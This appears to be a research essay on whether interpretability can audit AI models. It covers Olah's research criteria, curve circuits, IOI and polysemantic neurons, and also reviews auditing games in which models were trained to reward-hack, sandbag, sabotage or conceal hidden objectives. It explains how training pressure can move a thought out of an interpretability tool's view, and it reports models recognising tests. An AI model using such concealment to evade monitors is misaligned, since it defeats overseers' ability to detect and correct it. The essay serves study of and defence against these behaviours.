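His other caution was about using interpretability during training. If developers optimise a model so that it does not appear to think certain thoughts, he wrote, gradient descent (the usual way of adjusting weights in training) "will find a way to hide those thoughts". Suppose developers add a penalty to the model's error whenever an interpretability tool detects something they dislike:

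total error = task error + λ × tool's reading

Here λ sets the size of the penalty. The total falls if the model stops having the thought, as the developers hope, but it falls just as much if the thought moves to where the tool doesn't detect it.

For example, suppose the first of two neurons in a model represents "this is a test" with an activation of 3, while the second is at 0. The tool reads the first neuron. A later neuron takes input from both, with weights of 1 and 0, so it receives 3. Now suppose training moves the activation of 3 to the second neuron and changes the later weights to 0 and 1. The later neuron still receives 3 and the model behaves exactly as before, but the tool now reads 0. The developers no longer get a warning and may believe they have removed the problem.

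Christiano did not know whether any interpretability method would ever withstand this kind of pressure. But he thought many uses of interpretability would create less pressure, such as studying a model without training it on the findings. A model might also learn to hide its thinking without gradient descent pushing it to. He thought hiding it this way could be extremely hard, and that careful observers would probably see it happening.

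Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, was more hopeful when he summarised Olah's section in the Alignment Newsletter. He thought it had the clearest path to impact of the four research directions in the call. He argued that people are much more likely to catch problems if they understand the algorithm a network is running, especially when the network "is deliberately optimizing against us". He also thought this was one of the few areas where nearly everyone agreed that more progress would be especially valuable. Shah and Christiano agree that interpretability would be valuable, but hiding matters most in the case Shah singled out, an uncooperative model. By 2023, with critics like Segerie, it was no longer accurate to say that nearly everyone agreed.

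### What audits with planted faults have found

Researchers have since tried to measure how well auditors perform. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have some undesirable behaviour, and a second group tries to identify the behaviour without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran an influential auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of four teams found the objective. This was encouraging, but the game involved only one model and four teams, and it included no harmless models to measure how often teams would raise false alarms.

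Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They used 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations and secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They combined two methods of teaching each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess to it, which gave 56 models. Another language model acted as the auditor and ended each investigation with ten guesses, which counted as a success if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool set.

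With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The researchers then gave it black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, and white-box tools, which use the model's internals. One black-box tool let the auditor write the first words of the model's answer and have the model continue. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, "activation oracles" (language models trained to describe another model's activations in words) and steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the activations to change the model's behaviour.

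The best results came from black-box tools in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the answers. The three such tools had success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. How much the white-box tools helped depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | How it learned not to confess | Average effect of white-box tools | Strongest black-box results |
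|---|---|---|---|
| From documents describing it | Imitating answers that don't confess | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
| From documents describing it | Explicit penalty for confessing | Success fell by 3.5 points | 82.6% |
| From example conversations | Imitating answers that don't confess | Almost none | Modest gains |
| From example conversations | Explicit penalty for confessing | Success fell by 3.8 points | No tool of any kind gained more than 2.1 points |

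Sparse autoencoders did help in particular cases. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The auditor identified this in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to regulation and criticism of government. The auditor succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the black-box tools.

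Another case bears more directly on Olah's last premise, because the auditor saw a relevant part of the model's internals and still missed the fault. The model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the auditor asked generic questions about coding and puzzles.

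Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, found a similar ranking. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One model gave advice that assumed the user was female but refused to say so. White-box tools consistently improved an AI auditor's guesses, but making the model continue from an opening such as "My secret is" was again the most effective method, in all settings. The auditors knew what kind of secret they were looking for, so the study tested whether they could find something foreseen.

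The ranking is less clear when the fault is sandbagging, meaning that a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models, some sandbagging and some harmless. The team classified one of the five correctly, then two once it could also train the models. Random guessing would get two and a half right on average. Probes on the models' internals looked more promising than black-box methods but also raised false alarms. Five models are too few to establish success rates, but the results do show that auditors need to test a method on harmless models too before trusting it.

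Behavioural methods did well in an easier game at Anthropic. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to conceal it, and added two harmless models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor then classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own scores and summary pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, sometimes including statements of intent to sabotage, but the agent left it out when summarising thousands of transcripts. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection that summaries lose exceptions therefore applies to summaries of behaviour as well as to summaries of networks.

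None of these games tested Olah's premise in full, because no auditor had a readable algorithm for the whole model. The sparse autoencoder tool in *AuditBench* reported the most active features in one layer on 50 generic prompts. Those features show what the model was representing, but Olah wanted an account of how it computed its answers. A better tool might change the ranking. *AuditBench* cites work by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent compared a model's activations before and after additional training. That agent inferred the subject of the training significantly more accurately than agents that only prompted the model.

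But the games were also easier than real audits in some ways. The auditor in *AuditBench* knew there was a hidden behaviour and had ten guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues also warned that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a problem that develops gradually. On the evidence so far, I expect an auditor with limited time to find more by prompting a model in many ways than by using current interpretability tools, though the best audits would use both.

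### How Anthropic uses interpretability in its own audits

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on testing and risks, with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 called the model the company's most aligned to date on its automated behavioural audit. Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get around restrictions or access services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it checked. The card puts its analyses of the model's internals under the heading "Reliability of this assessment". The card for Claude Opus 4.8 likewise grouped pilot use, a review of training data and the behavioural audit under "Primary behavioral evidence".

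This suggests using interpretability to check whether behaviour in tests can be trusted, a smaller job than the one Olah described. A model that recognises a test might behave better because of it, and might never write down that it has done so. According to *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, evidence from the model's internals indicated that in about 29% of behavioural audit transcripts it privately considered that it might be in a test, a figure an auditor could not have produced from the transcripts alone.

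In another system card, Anthropic described running behavioural audits while inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested. If a model behaves worse in these audits, some of its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. This method tests for one part of a treacherous turn without reverse engineering the whole model. But it is possible because people foresaw the problem and knew what to look for, so it would not find a failure that nobody had imagined.

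The accuracy of the 29% figure also depends on the method used to detect the recognition. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimated test awareness in that later model. It also notes that most of the AI evaluators come from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may agree because they share assumptions. The critique concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe.

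### Critics of interpretability as a safety method

Segerie argued that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they could probably do it better without. He thought this was especially true of deception. If Google DeepMind announced that it had discovered deception in a language model, he expected that ordinary prompting would have played a large part. He also argued that interpretability mostly explains phenomena that people have already discovered by other means. For example, researchers first observed "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, and only then studied the mechanism.

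The auditing games largely support Segerie's view of which tools find planted behaviours. The work on unspoken test awareness is a counterexample, because the model's outputs don't show that awareness.

In a comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo strongly disagreed with this way of judging new science. He wrote that big breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. This is a good reason not to demand a complete plan from researchers, but it would apply to almost any young field, so it can't show that interpretability deserves more money than competing research. Vaintrob's *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* focused on the burden of proof. Vaintrob took Segerie to be claiming that interpretability fails to improve safety noticeably in the vast majority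 of plausible futures. A claim that broad can be challenged with plausible assumptions about how models work, even if those assumptions might turn out to be false.

Hendrycks and Hiscott relied more on the field's track record. They described a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, in which DeepMind researchers spent months identifying components involved in a single task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components performed less well, so the explanation was incomplete. They also cited Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. In one of its tests, sparse autoencoders had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

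Hendrycks and Hiscott still supported looking inside models, but they favoured a "top-down" approach, representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first explaining each neuron or circuit. They noted that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule. The steering tools in *AuditBench* work in a broadly similar way, and their mixed results show that the top-down approach can also be unreliable. One version was among the strongest white-box tools, while another, meant to make models more honest, cut the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Models steered towards honesty often reported misalignment they did not have, which gave the auditor false leads.

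Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a similar concern about complex systems but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that a divide-and-conquer strategy fails to show how a trained system works as a whole, and that safety requires this functional understanding. They propose mechanistic interpretability, using coordinated strategies from the life sciences. Biologists study both molecules and whole organisms, so the comparison with other complex systems doesn't settle which level AI researchers should start from.

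*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* offers a more modest defence of interpretability, as one valuable component among several rather than a way to certify a model as safe on its own. The other components include black-box methods, such as setting traps that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. The essay also objects to holding only black-box methods to a high standard of rigour, since neither approach is highly reliable. If their weaknesses differ, using both could still catch more than either alone. For a funder, this makes interpretability worth supporting for what it adds to other methods. That is a lower bar than Olah's standard of full understanding, and researchers can measure progress against it now.

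## What a proposal had to show and what full understanding meant

The kind of audit Olah wanted needs an account of a whole network, which nobody had in 2021. So in the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted, he set six requirements for projects, which he called desiderata, and offered three possible definitions of fully understanding a network.

### The six requirements

1. Research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand. It isn't enough to describe what a model does, because the researcher has to connect the behaviour to the weights that produce it.
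2. Olah preferred a rigorous understanding of a narrow part of a model to a looser understanding of the whole. The curve detector study fits this well, since it spent months on a thousandth of InceptionV1's neurons.
3. Methods should be able to discover algorithms that nobody anticipated. They should not assume in advance what computation a network contains, since an auditor looking for unforeseen failures can't know that either.
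4. It should be possible to apply the methods to standard, widely used networks.
5. Methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding, so no part of the network should be out of reach in principle.
6. With enough human effort, the methods should plausibly scale to complete understanding. For example, the work should not grow exponentially with the size of the model or the complexity of the computation.

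Of the last two requirements, a path to full understanding concerns how much of a network a method can explain, and scaling concerns how much work that takes. Testing every combination of a network's neurons being on or off would leave nothing out, but n neurons have 2ⁿ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. A researcher who instead spent one working day on each neuron would need about 40 years for InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons, but 40 people could do it in a year, and doubling the number of neurons would only double the work.

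A method can avoid exponential growth and still be very expensive. InceptionV1 has about 50 million pairs of neurons to examine, and a network 100 times larger would have about 10,000 times as many. Because that growth is quadratic, examining every pair would meet the requirement, although no funder could pay to do it on a large language model.

The requirements exclude some common kinds of interpretability research and leave others in doubt.

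| Requirement | Probe for a concept chosen in advance | Saliency map | Study of a tiny purpose-built network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps parameters to algorithms | No, it predicts a label from activations | No, it marks pixels | Often |
| Rigorous about a narrow part | It can be | It covers one image, not one part of the model | Yes |
| Can find unanticipated algorithms | No | It can surprise, but it shows no algorithm | Depends on how researchers chose the task |
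| Applies to standard networks | Yes | Yes | Only if the method carries over |
| Has a path to full understanding | No | No | Only if the method carries over |
| Effort doesn't explode | Each probe is cheap, but probes never add up to an algorithm | Every image needs a new map | Unclear until someone tries a larger network |

Tiny networks are the hardest case to judge. Olah required that the methods apply to standard networks, so an applicant could study a tiny one if they had a good argument that their method would carry over. But if researchers design a task around an algorithm they already know and then find that algorithm in the network, they have shown very little about whether their method can discover algorithms they didn't expect.

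I think the ban on prior assumptions is best read as letting a method assume the form of the answer but not its content. A strict reading would also exclude Olah's own approach, which assumes that networks consist of features and circuits. The Circuits researchers did well by the looser standard. They looked inside the network and found high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Shah pointed out in an earlier issue of the Alignment Newsletter that nobody had hypothesised these, though people could have predicted curve detectors.

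Shah also described an ability that researchers could not explain by looking inside the network. CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes even which part of the city, but the researchers could not find a San Francisco neuron or any sign of a computation like "California + city".

### Three definitions of full understanding

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, slides for a talk, Olah (2020) had challenged researchers to fully understand a single network. He thought success would profoundly change the discussion of neural networks, even if it took immense effort. He also asked how to formalise the goal, and the three definitions in the 2021 section are his answers.

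In a proof by induction, researchers have a theory of what every neuron does (or every feature, if they describe the network in terms of combinations of neurons) and prove it one layer at a time. They assume their theory of one layer is correct, then show that the weights turn that layer's features into the ones they claimed for the next layer.

For example, suppose a network looks at three pixels in a row, left (L), middle (M) and right (R), each either 0 for dark or 1 for bright. It has two neurons in its first layer and one in its second:

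A = max(0, L + M − 1)

B = max(0, M + R − 1)

C = max(0, A + B − 1)

The theory is that A detects a bright pair on the left, B detects a bright pair on the right, and C detects a bright line across all three pixels. A is 1 when L and M are both 1, and otherwise 0, so the theory of A is correct. The same reasoning works for B. The researcher can then take those two theories as given without checking the pixels again. C is 1 only when A and B are both 1, which means both pairs are bright, so the whole line is bright.

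This proof holds only for the inputs it covers. If pixels can be brighter than 1, the image 3, 0, 3 gives A = 2, B = 2 and C = 3. The supposed line detector then responds three times as strongly to a row with a hole in the middle as to a real line. Tests on ordinary images would never show this, but a researcher who tried to extend the proof to brighter pixels would find that the theory of A no longer held. Olah saw a related advantage in this definition, since people could use the same process to verify certain kinds of safety claims.

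Theories of real neurons are rarely this exact. The neurons studied in *Curve Detectors* also have a weak preference for small lines at right angles to the curve, which the team called "combing". A theory that mentions only the curve is slightly wrong, and the error carries over into any reasoning about the next layer. If each layer's theory holds in 99% of cases and the errors are independent, reasoning through 20 layers holds in only about 82% of cases (0.99²⁰). A proof about a real network therefore has to track how large the errors can become.

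The definition also requires a theory for every neuron. Olah thought researchers could eventually meet this requirement by studying features one at a time, provided people can understand every feature. He admitted that this assumption "is doing a lot of work".

Olah's example of explaining every parameter was the connection in InceptionV1 from a wheel detector (mixed4b:373) to a car detector (mixed4c:447). The weights must be positive only at the bottom of the grid, because that is where cars have wheels.

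This explains the sign and position of the weights but not their size, such as why one weight might be 0.4 and not 0.2. It is also an explanation after the fact. If the weights had been positive in the middle as well, someone could have explained this by saying that distant cars have their wheels nearer the middle of the image. Olah said his example had high explanatory power in the sense of the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, for whom a good hypothesis makes a surprising fact unsurprising. But ideally he wanted a theory that could predict parameters nobody had looked at, or the effect of changing them.

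Olah noted that predicting unseen parameters is awkward because researchers develop their theories by looking at the parameters. They could hold some back, as they do with test data. Predicting the effect of a change is easier to try. According to Olah's 2020 slides, removing a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals that faced right. However, he warned in 2021 that the effects of changing a parameter often don't follow naturally even from a full understanding. That makes it hard to know when a failed prediction counts against a theory.

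**Rewriting the network by hand.** Researchers reproduce the network with handwritten weights, working from their theory without consulting the original. In his slides, Olah called this a "clean room" reimplementation, a software term for writing a compatible program from a description without seeing the original code. A vague label like "car detector" is not much help here, because the researchers have to choose weights that detect cars.

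A copy can behave differently from the original even when the programmer has the original weights. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* examined a version of the network that a software library had converted to another programming framework. It found that small differences in a normalisation layer, which rescales activations, significantly changed the model's behaviour. A theory of features and weights could easily leave out such a layer.

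### How a network can meet one definition and fail another

Suppose a network is given a name and outputs that person's telephone number, for 10,000 people. Researchers find one neuron for each name, with outgoing weights that produce the right number. They can prove this for each neuron and explain every weight (for example, one is large because Ms Smith's number begins with 7). But they can't derive Ms Smith's number from any theory of how the network works, so they can't rewrite the network without looking up the numbers in it or in a telephone book.

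Language models also store many facts, so nobody should expect to rewrite one from theory alone. An auditor would not need this as long as the researchers understood how the model used those facts.

The reverse can happen with the three-pixel network. A researcher who has seen only its answers might write:

C′ = max(0, L + M + R − 2)

The rewrite gives the same answers as the original for dark and bright pixels, but nothing in it corresponds to A or B, so it doesn't explain the neurons. For the image 2, 0, 1, the original gives 0 and the rewrite gives 1.

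Olah didn't specify how closely a handwritten network has to match, or on which inputs. Requiring identical weights would be too strict, because doubling A's incoming weights and constant while halving its weight into C changes the parameters but not C's output on any input. But it wouldn't be enough to require the same answers on ordinary inputs, since the original may mishandle unusual ones in ways no one foresaw. The inductive definition suits an audit best because researchers must account for the neurons the network actually has.

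### Whether the curve circuits met the definitions

Olah wrote that all three definitions had "all roughly been achieved for curve circuits". The evidence is much better for some than for others.

The case for the inductive definition is fairly good. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, so the team could trace the neurons that feed them back to the pixels. According to Olah's slides, coverage of early vision was about 80%. The team relied on feature visualizations, drawn curves and the largest weights, which together make a strong argument but not a proof.

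The claim that they had explained every parameter is harder to defend, because they had not worked out what many of the smaller weights did.

Olah attempted the kind of rewriting that the rewriting definition called for. He wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an artificial network, with hundreds of neurons over five layers building up to curve detectors. Cammarata expanded on it for *Curve Circuits*. Shah considered the working copy a powerful validation that at least the person who wrote the weights understood the curve detectors.

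However, Shah also noted that the handwritten version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. This gap is significant because it concerns the harder part of the task. Cammarata and colleagues described detecting curves across a wide variety of natural images as arguably unsolved in classical computer vision.

The clean-room test was also imperfect because Olah had already studied how the curve detectors were built, although he avoided looking at the model while he first wrote the replacement. In clean-room work, software companies usually have one team read the original and another write the copy. A stricter test would have someone who had never seen InceptionV1's weights write the replacement from the written theory.

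### Replacing part of a network

A more demanding test is to put the handwritten neurons into the original network and measure how well it still works. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano reported the team's preliminary finding that setting the curve neurons' activations to zero reduced accuracy by 3.3%, and that replacing the neurons with the handwritten version recovered half of the loss.

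Neel Nanda's *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, says instead that the handwritten neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. Both descriptions could be right. If the 3.3% is in percentage points, the network with handwritten neurons was about 1.65 points less accurate than the original, so it kept most of its performance, but it would have done so even with no curve neurons at all. Christiano's figure better measures how well the team understood the neurons, because it compares what the handwritten neurons contributed with what the original ones did.

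Christiano thought this was the right kind of experiment. His standard was that researchers should understand parts of a model well enough to replace them without making it perform worse. He believed a successful replacement would be much stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks.

He was less confident in this result because the sample was small enough that the improvement could be noise, though he doubted that all of it was. If the researchers had tested 1,000 images, for example, and the network had classified 70% correctly, the standard error of that accuracy would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, nearly as large as a recovery of 1.65 points. Testing both versions on the same images would reduce the uncertainty, but the researchers would still need a larger sample to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

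Christiano also thought that recovering half of the loss might be easier than it sounds. Setting a neuron to zero can do more harm than just removing the information it carries. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 3 and 5, and a later neuron subtracts 4 from it. The result is normally between −1 and 1, but setting the first neuron to zero makes it −4. Replacing the first neuron with a constant 4 would undo most of the damage without detecting anything.

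This concern seems weaker for curve detectors, which rarely fire, so later neurons usually receive zeros from them anyway. Still, a crude replacement that responded to edges in roughly the right places might recover some of the accuracy, and comparing the handwritten neurons with such a replacement would have made the result more informative.

He also had reservations about choosing curve detectors, because they might be among the easiest circuits, and replacing even one random neuron in an image model could be much harder. But he thought the team could get much cleaner results with more work, since their version used greyscale and they had listed several obvious improvements. He suggested that someone starting an applied alignment project try to "finish the job" on curve detectors before moving on to a similarly complex neuron.

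Christiano would have relaxed some of the rules Olah followed. He thought researchers could replace a neuron with any efficient function of earlier neurons, without having to set weights in the same architecture. They could also compare their version with the original, study the errors and revise it. He would have been happy with a replacement for a single orientation of curve detector.

These changes make it easier to build a good replacement, but also to build one without understanding it. A researcher could train another network to imitate the curve neurons, and it might replace them perfectly while being just as hard to understand. Christiano acknowledged that going back and forth with the original would require a subtler judgement about whether the researcher really understood the algorithm. His standard therefore also needs to require that people can follow the replacement.

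Average accuracy is also weak evidence about rare cases. The replacement standard is a good way to check an explanation of normal behaviour, but an auditor looking for a rare exception would also need something closer to the inductive proof.

### Why Christiano put depth before scale

Olah already preferred a rigorous understanding of a small part of a network, and Christiano said he would lean slightly further that way. Christiano thought the main difficulty was that researchers almost never understood even small pieces of a network well, not that they had good methods that scaled badly.

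He gave several reasons not to worry much about scale yet. He thought that even in the worst case, there was a very good chance people could eventually automate the literal steps a researcher takes, efficiently enough to apply them to the largest models. He also expected each detailed study to teach researchers more about how networks are organised and how to study the next one. If computing power were the only obstacle, he would expect extremely rapid progress, because interpretability would then be one of the easier parts of machine learning.

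Christiano said he would change his mind and suggest focusing on scale if researchers had understood many small circuits, but the work was not getting easier and they were not learning anything general from it. In 2021 there were very few examples of deep understanding beyond low-level vision.

The automation argument looks more realistic now that language models can run whole audits, as in *AuditBench*. But an automated method has the same gaps as the manual one. A program that repeated the curve study on every neuron in a large model might produce millions of explanations that each recover half of what the neuron contributes. This supports Christiano's order of work, because someone has to know what a good explanation looks like before a program can produce good ones in bulk.

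Christiano and Olah differed more on which models to study. Christiano thought smaller models were more likely to be tractable, and he was "a bit skeptical" of Olah's "Valley of Confused Abstractions", the idea that models of middling ability are harder to interpret than either simpler or more capable ones. He conceded that Olah had much more experience, and that studying a very small model, such as one trained to recognise handwritten digits, might only lead to arguments about what it means to "understand" a linear regression.

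### How far later work has met the definitions

Some of the most complete explanations since 2021 have been of small networks trained on arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer that learned to add two numbers modulo 113, which means dividing their sum by 113 and taking the remainder. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

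Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns numbers into angles and adds the angles. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It can then combine them by a standard identity:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The network uses both to give each possible answer c a score:

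cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by one still scores about 0.998, so the correct answer barely stands out. With k = 40, the same wrong answer scores about −0.61. The network adds the scores from several frequencies, which makes the correct answer much easier to pick out.

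This is a good example of an unanticipated algorithm, because few people would have guessed that a network would use trigonometry to add whole numbers. It also shows why matching outputs isn't enough for the rewriting definition. A one-line program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder gives the right answers, but it doesn't show how the network gets them. To support their account, Nanda and colleagues had to examine the weights and activations and test what happened when they removed particular frequencies.

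Even in this simple setting, researchers have disagreed about what the networks compute. Later work described two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza, in transformers with different forms of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that both kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm, using representations with equivalent topology and geometry. Their method examines more than individual neurons and weights. If they are right, researchers could explain every neuron in two networks and still miss that both implement the same algorithm.

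Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) brought interpretability closer to Olah's idea of a proof in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained small transformers to pick the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy. One way to prove such a bound is to run the model on every possible list. With 64 possible numbers, there are about 16.8 million lists of four (64⁴) and about 10³⁶ lists of 20. Olah wanted methods that avoid this exponential growth.

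Understanding the model makes a shorter proof possible. For example, if researchers can show that the model always pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output, they don't have to check every list separately. Gross and colleagues compared more than a hundred proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Researchers can therefore measure an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how much accuracy the proof still guarantees.

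The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent structure add up. Suppose 1,000 unexplained weights each contribute an error of at most 0.01. If the errors point in random directions, they typically add up to about 0.01 × √1,000, or 0.3. But a proof has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 10. The small weights that the curve researchers left unexplained would cause the same difficulty for anyone trying to turn their account into a proof.

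Researchers have still explained only parts of standard networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces a curve circuit in a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network with a very different design from InceptionV1. Line detectors combine into a curve detector, which then combines with other line detectors into a detector for the upper halves of curves. This progression from lines to curves resembles the one in InceptionV1, so at least some of what researchers learned from that network carries over.

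*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a test that resembles Christiano's in reverse. Researchers extracted a circuit from CLIP, kept its features and disrupted all the others. CLIP then did little better than with everything removed, and about as well as with a random set of features of the same size. When they kept a random set instead of the circuit, performance stayed poor however many of the other features they restored. CLIP therefore seems to need the circuit. But the circuit doesn't work without the rest of the model, so an auditor who understood every feature in the circuit would still not know how CLIP reached its answer.

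## Research directions: larger models and neurons with several meanings

You have to know a network's parts before you can rewrite it or prove anything about it, and Olah recommended that newcomers start by finding more of them. In the text that Bergal and Beckstead posted, he called this comparatively low-risk research. Someone who looks for a feature nobody has described will reliably find one, can study the circuit behind it, and will end up with a fairly interesting result. Practice with circuits also helps researchers avoid a common failure in interpretability, describing things that don't correspond to anything in the model. Each result makes the next one easier, since a neuron is easier to understand once you know what feeds into it.

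Olah was most interested in features that form in many different models, and in ones that appear only in very capable models and seem linked to new abilities. His example was the neurons in CLIP that respond to the same subject in a photograph and in writing.

### From curve circuits to GPT-3

Low-risk work may still be far too slow. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, while GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Olah used as an example, has 175 billion, or 3.5 million times as many. Symmetry had simplified parts of early vision by a factor of up to 50. If something similar simplified all of GPT-3 by that much, it would still be 70,000 times the size of the curve circuit. At three months for each piece the size of the curve circuit, one team would need 17,500 years.

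Olah called this the main weakness of the circuits approach. He hoped researchers would find more structure like the symmetry in early vision, and he gave two fictional examples of what a big success might look like.

In one scenario, large language models turn out to consist mostly of a couple of large families of neurons. One family stores facts, and three variables are enough to specify any neuron in it. Each neuron in GPT-3 reads from 12,288 numbers and writes to 12,288, so it has about 24,600 weights. Replacing them with three values would make the neuron's description about 8,000 times shorter.

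The other example was about modularity, the extent to which a network divides into parts that work fairly separately. In this example, researchers find a group of neurons that does all the model's social reasoning and makes up only 0.1% of the model. If the model were deliberately trying to mislead people, the attempt would show up there. In GPT-3, 0.1% is 175 million parameters, as many as in 3,500 curve circuits. Studying them would still take a hundred teams about nine years at the old pace, but someone could imagine paying for it. The auditors would also need to be sure that the other 99.9% of the model couldn't mislead anyone.

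Olah asked applicants to show that their chosen structure simplified the study of features and circuits, and to argue that the effect would be large in big models. He thought that scaling might eventually depend on many people or on automation, but that both would be hard to study in 2021.

### A circuit for choosing between two names

A year later, in *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019 with about 124 million parameters, completes a sentence in ordinary language. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary".

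Their explanation uses attention heads. Each head computes how much attention to pay to every earlier position in the text, then copies over some of what it finds there. GPT-2 small has 144 of them, and the team's circuit includes 26, which do roughly the following:

1. Some heads notice that "John" has already appeared.
2. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from John.
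3. "Name mover" heads attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

To find the circuit, the team worked backwards from the answer. They ran the model on the original sentence, but replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let this change affect the rest of the model only along chosen paths. If the model's preference for Mary then fell sharply, that path mattered.

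They measured the preference as the difference between the raw scores, or logits, that the model gives the two names. The average difference was 3.56, which makes Mary about 35 times as likely as John. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average value, the difference fell only to 3.10, so the circuit accounts for 87% of the preference.

This is 87% of one narrow behaviour, on sentences from 15 templates. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because a smaller circuit without several of the heads did about as well. The larger circuit includes these heads because the team found, unexpectedly, that knocking out all the name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%. "Backup" heads that normally do other things took over the name movers' function.

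A complete account should therefore keep matching the model when researchers damage both in the same way. The circuit did so when they damaged random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. But when they searched for the sets that would cause the most disagreement, they found some that left the circuit and the model 3.09 apart. This gap also happens to be 87% of the original difference, but here the percentage measures what the circuit misses.

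The backup heads count against the view that models are modular. An auditor might find and remove the part of a model that misleads people, then discover that another part now does the same job. Studying the model in its normal state would not have shown that the other part could do this.

The circuit did help the team predict a failure. The model works by detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated Mary as well. The model then gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence that repeated John instead had no such effect. Wang and colleagues admitted that people could have found these examples without the circuit, given enough effort, but the prediction is better evidence than a plausible explanation of each head.

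The team didn't study the MLP layers (the ordinary layers of neurons between the attention layers), although the model can't do the task when all of them after the first are knocked out. They also couldn't explain what determines where the heads in the second step attend. In a preliminary look at the larger GPT-2 medium, some of the heads that directly affected the answer attended to neither name, which suggests a more complicated mechanism.

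Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because success is easy to score and partly because there was already a circuit to compare with. The task is convenient, but GPT-3 is about 1,400 times larger than GPT-2 small.

### Why neurons with several meanings obstruct an audit

An attention head is a large component and may do unrelated jobs in different kinds of text. Neurons are much smaller, so they seem better suited to a detailed account. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they have several meanings, and Olah thought this made circuits much harder to study and audit.

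Suppose auditors checking a model for bias find that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron. They would probably conclude that the model is biased. Now suppose they find that a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron. These meanings can be paired in nine ways, and only the pairing of "female" with "nurse" is the bias, so the connection might exist for another reason, such as that cars have wheels.

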